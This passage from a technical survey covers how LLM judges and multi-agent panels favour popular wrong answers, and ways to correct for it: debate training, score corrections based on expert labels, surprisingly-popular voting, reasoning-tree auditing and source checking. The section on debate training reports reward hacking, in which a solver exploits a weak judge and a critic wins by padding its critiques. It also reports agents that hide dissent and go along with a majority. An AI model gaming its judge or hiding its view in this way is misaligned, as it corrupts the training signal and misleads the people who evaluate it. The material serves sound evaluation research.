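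Requiring a unanimous decision lowered accuracy in the uniform panels from 49.0% to 44.0%, a net loss of 19 correct answers across 386 panels. About 16 panels failed to agree, and the researchers counted them as wrong, so much of the loss may be due to deadlock rather than agreement on the wrong answer.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, describe when a correct minority can win over a group. Let $c$ be the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and let $a$ be the chance that it then adopts that answer privately. Let $\rho$ be how readily agents reconsider when they see dissent, and $r$ the chance that reconsidering leads to the right answer. A small correct minority grows only if

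$$c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}, \qquad \gamma = \rho(2r - 1).$$

With $a = 0.5$, $\rho = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, $\gamma$ is 0.6 and the threshold is about 0.55. In the first rounds, the minority grows by 27% if dissenters hide their view 30% of the time and shrinks by 28% if they hide it 80% of the time.

In tests with nine language models, discussion helped less when agents hid more of their dissent, and telling them to answer honestly increased the benefit. Models that reasoned before answering hid less dissent but adopted the majority's answer more readily, so turning reasoning off also helped. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that agents that yield to a unanimous majority can still represent their original premise internally.

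The formula also suggests why a popular wrong answer is harder to overturn than an ordinary mistake. It assumes that agents who think again usually reach the right answer. If a misconception is attractive enough that $r$ falls below one half, $\gamma$ becomes negative, and a small correct minority shrinks even if every member speaks up.

An ally helps only some models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), small models facing seven peers went along with a wrong answer 27.8% of the time with no allies and 29.2% with one. The rate fell to 3.5% only with four allies, which put the wrong answer in the minority. Large models went along with it only 7.1% of the time even with no allies.

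### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can keep a model from exploiting its judge's mistakes during training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model being trained both wrote solutions and criticized them. The solver's basic reward was $r$, the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was $1 - r$.

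Without a critic, the judge soon accepted more and more wrong solutions, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy reached 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing longer critiques, which the judge favored. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50–150 words, and that could be too short to explain an unfamiliar specialist point.

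### What a rare domain requires

Debate can correct a popular wrong answer only if a debater knows the right one. Carro et al. and Rahman et al. guaranteed this by assigning one debater to the true side. In practice, a model has to propose the rare answer or recognize that the popular one is wrong. Two copies of the same model often make the same mistake. The critic then endorses the error, which gives the judge even more reason to accept it.

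The judge also has to understand the reason for the rare answer, which is hardest when that reason is a fact it has never encountered.

Debate corrects an error only when both requirements are met, so their rates multiply. Suppose a debater knows the right answer in 40% of conflict cases, and the judge accepts it 35% of the time, about the rate at which people corrected their errors in the study by Carro and colleagues. Debate then corrects only 14% of the popular wrong answers. If it also changes 5% of the judge's right answers to wrong ones, it can lower average accuracy while reducing the popularity tilt. For example, the judge from the first section, which always picks the popular answer, gets all 80 ordinary cases right and all 20 conflict cases wrong. After debate, it would get 76 ordinary cases and about 3 conflict cases right, for a total of 79 instead of 80, but its tilt would fall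 from 100 points to 81.

None of these studies compares popular false beliefs with equally plausible obscure ones. Researchers could do so by finding questions that a judge gets wrong on its own, sorting its errors by how many other models make them, and having one debater in every debate argue for the right answer. If debate corrected common errors less often than unusual ones when the judge was equally confident in both, popularity would be making the common errors harder to correct.

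## Correcting the bias with expert labels, evidence and better voting

When debate fails to correct a popular wrong answer, developers can use expert labels to measure the judge's errors and correct its scores, combine models' answers with a better rule than majority vote, or check answers against outside sources.

### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge passes 66% of a system's answers. The system's true accuracy may be higher or lower, because the judge rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. Expert labels on a sample give estimates of both rates. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Then

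$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

If both rates are 0.9, the corrected accuracy is (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 70%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The formula still works if the experts' sample contains a different share of correct answers than the answers being graded. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity have to be the same in both sets, and they won't be if the judge favors popular answers and one set contains more of them.

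Suppose system A is right 40% of the time and its errors are popular ones. The judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. System B is right 60% of the time, often with rare answers, and the judge accepts 70% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The pass rates are

$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.60 = 74\%, \qquad 0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 46\%.$$

| | System A (%) | System B (%) |
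|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 40 | 60 |
| Observed pass rate | 74 | 46 |
| Corrected with rates of 0.9, measured on common subjects | 80 | 45 |
| Corrected with each system's own rates | 40 | 60 |

The judge puts the worse system 28 points ahead, and correcting with the rates from common subjects increases its lead to 35 points. This will happen whenever two systems share the same rates, because the difference between their corrected scores is

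$$\frac{\text{pass rate}_A - \text{pass rate}_B}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

The denominator is between 0 and 1 for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. A shared correction therefore widens the gap and cannot reverse a wrong ranking.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a shared correction made a judge's error larger. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind. The shared rates seem to come from Qwen's answers, for which the correction's denominator was 0.382, since 12.7/0.382 is about 33. For Gemma's answers, the denominator was only 0.094, which means the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The study doesn't report whether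 Gemma's errors were popular answers, so something other than popularity may have caused the judge's errors.

Fiedler recommends reporting each system's denominator and not sharing rates between systems when the denominators clearly differ. But passing this check doesn't guarantee an accurate correction. On mathematics questions, the difference between the denominators could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically equal.

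A judge that grades against its own answers can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose a judge answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two better models get all of those right plus some others, scoring 75% and 90%. The first agrees with the judge on 95% of the questions and the second on only 80%, so the judge ranks the more accurate model lower. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that such a judge ranks all models of this kind in reverse order of accuracy.

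### Measuring the error rates separately

The obvious fix is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each system or each kind of answer. For features such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates within each group, correcting each group's score and then averaging the groups. The same method could work for popularity. Nobody knows in advance which questions are conflict cases, but a developer can count how many other models gave the same answer and group the answers by that count.

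Estimating separate rates takes many more labels, and the correction becomes imprecise when the judge is poor. If experts label 100 random answers from system A, the corrected accuracy has a margin of error of about 23 points, even with unlimited judge verdicts. Ignoring the judge and counting how many of the 100 answers are right gives a margin of about 10 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the experts alone. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be at least 85% accurate to meet their condition, even in the most favorable case, where half the system's answers are right. At 90% accuracy, it helps only if the system's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot responses, met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

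### How many expert labels a judge can save

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's pass rate on a large set of one system's answers. It then adds the experts' pass rate minus the judge's on a small random sample of those answers. For system A, the judge passes 74% of answers and is 34 points too generous on average, so the corrected estimate is 40%. The correction works whatever the reason for the judge's errors, as long as the sample comes from the same system's answers. In Fiedler's biology test, a refined version of this method recovered the right ranking but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

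Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can replace more than half of the expert labels, no matter how many answers the judge grades.

The argument has two steps. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the judge's. The judge's verdicts can account for at most a share $\rho^2$ of the variation in the experts' verdicts, and expert labels have to supply the rest. So $n$ labels combined with a judge are worth at most

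$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without one. The second step shows that if the judge disagrees with the experts at least as often as the model is wrong, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. The labels are then worth at most $2n$.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge agrees with the experts on 90. The most useful judge with that agreement rate rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Then $\rho^2$ is about 0.44, and 100 expert labels are worth 180. If the judge instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five right ones, its agreement rate is still 90%, but 100 labels are worth only about 125.

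The proof assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that experts label a random sample and that the estimate is correct on average. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises from two to four.

Models often make many mistakes in rare domains, so a judge may agree with the experts more often than the model is right. The limit then doesn't apply, but the savings can still be small. In the earlier example, the judge agrees with experts on 62% of system A's answers and only 40% of those answers are right, yet 100 labels are worth at most 118 for system A and 153 for system B.

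In tests on the general-knowledge exam MMLU and on MT-Bench, using AI judges more than halved the number of labels needed only when strong judges graded a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, as with computer-checked proofs. Sampling different kinds of answers can also help, but in tests, adding a judge to this sampling rarely saved more than half the labels.

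### Voting that can overturn a majority

These corrections change a system's average score but not the verdict on any single answer. To recover a correct answer that only a minority gives, developers need a different way of combining votes.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The method then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

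Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people say yes, and 90% would if Philadelphia were the capital. People know both figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, and at first they consider both answers equally likely.

A person whose own impression is yes then puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 60%, and predicts that

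$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 60 = 78\%$$

of people will say yes. A person who says no puts the chance at 20% and predicts 66%. The average prediction is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66, or about 73%.

| Answer | Predicted votes (%) | Actual votes (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 73 | 60 | −13 |
| No | 27 | 40 | +13 |

"No" wins, although most people said yes. The people who know about Harrisburg expect others to be misled, so they predict that many will say yes. Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped in the experiment, because both sides were about equally confident. Unlike PopDebias, the rule marks down a popular answer only if it is less popular than people expected.

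Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge.

Most artworks are cheap, so an art professional who is unsure will sensibly guess a low price. In the experiment with art prices, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals had only a 10% chance. Each person had already allowed for the rarity of expensive art, and the vote counted that consideration once per person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect required only about 25% of the votes to choose a high price, instead of 50%.

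### Voting rules for language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted the surprisingly popular rule to language models. They estimated how each model would vote from how often the models' answers had matched on other questions, rather than asking the models for predictions. In a simulation with two options and four models that were 60% to 90% accurate, the rule scored 79.9% and majority voting scored 85.1%. An inverse version, which predicts the votes as if each model had given a different answer, scored 90.5%.

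Ai and colleagues suggest that language models lack the systematic biases that the original rule corrects. Their simulation can't establish that, because it shuffles the options and averages over all the questions. The predictions therefore contain no information about which answer to a particular question is tempting, and the original rule relied on that information. Their main proof also assumes that models make independent errors, which isn't true when models share a popular wrong answer. A fairer test would ask each model to predict how other models will answer each question.

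Their most accurate method gives better models more weight. For a model with accuracy $x$ on questions with $K$ options, the weight is

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)x}{1-x}.$$

With four options, a 90% accurate model has a weight of 3.3 and a 60% accurate one has a weight of 1.5. The more accurate model therefore outvotes two weaker models that agree with each other, but not three.

The team estimates each model's accuracy without an answer key, from how well its answers fit the other models', and weights its answers accordingly. On MMLU, this raised the accuracy of four models' combined answers from 89.3% to 90.4%. On the 13,886 questions where at least two of the models chose the same wrong option, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 24.8%. This suggests that weighting can overcome some shared errors, though three quarters of those questions were still answered wrong. Estimating accuracy from agreement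 could also reward models for sharing popular mistakes. Each model's weight is the same for every question, so a model that knows a rare subject well but is otherwise mediocre would have little influence on the questions it knows best.

### Comparing answers where their reasoning parts

Voting on final answers ignores the reasons for them. AgentAuditor, a system that Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, instead looks for the step at which solutions diverge:

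1. It splits each model's solution into short steps.
2. It merges steps with the same meaning, so the solutions form a tree that branches where they differ.
3. At each branching point, an auditor model reads the steps that the solutions share and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch.
4. The process continues along the chosen branch until it reaches an answer.

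The team also trained the auditor on problems with known answers, so that it would rely less on how many models supported each branch.

The next table separates questions where the majority was right from those where only a minority was right. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AMC contains harder problems from a mathematics competition.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right (%) | GSM8K, minority right (%) | AMC, majority right (%) | AMC, minority right (%) |
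|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Judge reads the full solutions | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Model solves the problem again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

On GSM8K, AgentAuditor recovered about two thirds of the correct minority answers, while an ordinary judge recovered almost none. The AMC results are less reliable because the sample may be tiny. AgentAuditor scored 81.8% and the judge 72.7%, which match 9 out of 11 and 8 out of 11.

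AgentAuditor also answered incorrectly 2.7% of the GSM8K questions that the majority had answered correctly. It therefore improves average accuracy only if there are fewer than about 24 questions that the majority gets right for each one that only a minority gets right (65.4/2.7). In the team's main tests, it improved accuracy by roughly 3 points on average.

The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may make fewer errors that show up in a single step. The results on minority answers also cover only mathematics, where a wrong answer usually contains a faulty step. If two models name different cities as a capital, there may be no reasoning to compare.

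Another approach is to train a model to read several solutions and write its own final answer. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and eight solutions per problem. The model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 45.9% for majority voting. Training only on problems where the majority was wrong worked less well (46.1%) than including some where it was right. The gains were largest when even the most common answer had few votes. When that answer had many votes, the trained model did about as well as majority voting, so this method may do little against a wrong answer that nearly every model gives.

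### When no model has the right answer

Choosing among the models' answers can't help if none of them is right. In the AIME 2025 test, at least one of the eight solutions was correct for 61.4% of the problems, so even a perfect selector would have failed on the other 38.6%. The surprisingly popular rule has the same limit. If nobody in a group has heard of Harrisburg, they will all say that Philadelphia is Pennsylvania's capital and expect everyone else to agree.

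This is probably common in rare domains. If four models each have a 10% chance of knowing an obscure fact and their errors are independent, all four miss it 66% of the time. Shared errors make that more likely. A model that combines solutions can write an answer that none of them contains, as Zhao and colleagues designed theirs to do. This helps when different solutions contain different parts of a proof, but a missing fact has to come from an outside source or an expert.

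### Checking risky agreement against sources

JuryProbe, the method Zhou and Lin used to measure how often judges accept the same false claims, also decides when to consult trusted sources. Developers first run a panel of three judges on claims they know to be false. JuryProbe marks the panel as risky if three conditions hold:

- The judges' false acceptances have an average correlation above 0.15.
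- All three judges accept a false claim more than 1.5 times as often as independent judges would.
- Chance would produce that much unanimous error less than 5% of the time.

If the panel is risky, the same judges recheck every claim the majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference text. Claims the majority rejected stay rejected. Otherwise, all the majority verdicts stand. The table shows the results on true claims and on false versions of them with one number changed.

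| Method | False claims accepted (%) | True claims accepted (%) | Extra judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without references | 42.7 | 58.1 | 0 |
| References only where judges disagree | 20.1 | 76.2 | 420 |
| JuryProbe | 0.0 | 58.1 | 454 |
| References for every claim | 0.0 | 100.0 | 900 |

Checking only the claims on which judges disagreed, a common way to save money, left 20.1% of the false claims accepted because all three judges had accepted them. JuryProbe removed these errors with about half as many extra calls as checking every claim. The errors in this test were fairly easy to catch because the references directly contradicted the changed numbers.

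JuryProbe does not recover correct answers that the judges reject. It left 42% of the true claims rejected, although the judges accepted all of them when they saw the references. This is a serious weakness in a rare domain, where a correct but unfamiliar answer may never be reviewed again. Developers could also check a sample of the rejections, though this would take more resources.

When JuryProbe marks a panel as risky, it acts exactly like a rule that checks every accepted claim, so its measurements affect only whether to apply that rule. That decision can also become wrong when the kind of claim changes. One panel passed the risk test on self-contradictory claims, but when the team replaced these with claims containing changed numbers, the unchecked panel accepted 42.9% of them.

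References can also distract a judge from other errors. When the judges checked every self-contradictory claim against a reference, they accepted 13.8% of them, compared with 1.3% without references. They may have been checking only whether the claim matched the reference.

### When sources are few or repeat the error

In these tests, the judges mostly received the right reference. A real system has to find one, and Zhou and Lin tested how well a simple keyword search could find evidence on scientific claims. For the false claims, the top three results included any relevant evidence only 43.7% of the time.

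| Reference | False claims accepted (%) | True claims accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 59.5 |
| Top search result | 1.6 | 29.5 |
| Top three search results | 2.1 | 32.6 |

Even this weak search prevented most false acceptances, but it also roughly halved the share of true claims that the judges accepted. When the search finds nothing relevant, a judge that can only accept or reject will tend to reject. This works poorly in rare domains, where a correct answer may have only one source and the search may miss it. A third verdict, "not enough evidence", would keep these answers for an expert to check.

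Searching is most useful when an authoritative source exists and the only problem is the models' failure to recall it. A single statute, chemical data sheet or archive record can settle a question that a panel of AI judges would get wrong.

Looking up evidence is much less useful when most sources repeat the popular error. Ten web pages that copied a wrong date from the same encyclopedia provide about as much evidence as one page, just as ten judges with the same blind spot provide about as much as one judge. Counting pages would then make the judge more confident in the mistake. Searching for evidence against the popular answer may help, but such a search failed to overturn most of the wrong unanimous answers in the medical test described earlier.

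A better procedure would search separately for each candidate answer, including rare ones, and trace every claim to its original source. The judge could then count independent sources instead of pages. This still fails if the original source is wrong or nobody has published the right answer. A new measurement or a computer-checked proof avoids the problem where the claim allows one.

### How to spend a small budget of expert time

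Suppose experts can label 200 of a judge's verdicts, and 5% of the verdicts concern conflict cases. A random sample of 200 would contain about 10 of those. If the judge is wrong on 60% of conflict cases, the estimate of that error rate would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

| Sample of 200 | Conflict cases | Margin for conflict cases (points) | Margin for the overall error rate (points) |
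|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 30 | 4.6 |
| Half from each group | 100 | 10 | 5.6 |

Sampling equal numbers from both groups makes the estimate for conflict cases three times as precise, and the overall estimate only slightly less so. The overall error rate has to weight each group by its real share:

$$0.95 \times 10\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 12.5\%.$$

Simply averaging the 200 labels would give 35%, which is far too high.

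Nobody knows which questions are conflict cases until an expert has answered them, but developers can look for likely ones, such as questions where one strong model disagrees with the rest, or where the favored answer names something much more famous than the alternatives. Disagreement among the judges is also a useful sign, but it shouldn't be the only one, because it won't reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

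Experts should therefore also check some of the verdicts on which all the judges agree, both acceptances and rejections, because the judges may all accept a popular wrong answer or reject a rare correct one. If experts check 60 randomly chosen answers that every judge accepted and find no mistakes, the error rate among all such answers is probably below 5%. If they find several mistakes, agreement among these judges isn't a good reason to skip expert review.

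Experts should answer each question before they see the judge's verdict, so that it doesn't sway them as GPT-4's answers swayed people in the study by Recchia and colleagues.

An expert can also write a reference answer instead of labeling a single response. This takes longer, but a judge can use the reference to grade every system that answers the same question, as in the finance study. References are therefore better for a fixed benchmark, while labels are better when new questions keep arriving. Developers should hold out some of the expert labels or references from the correction and use them to test whether it works.
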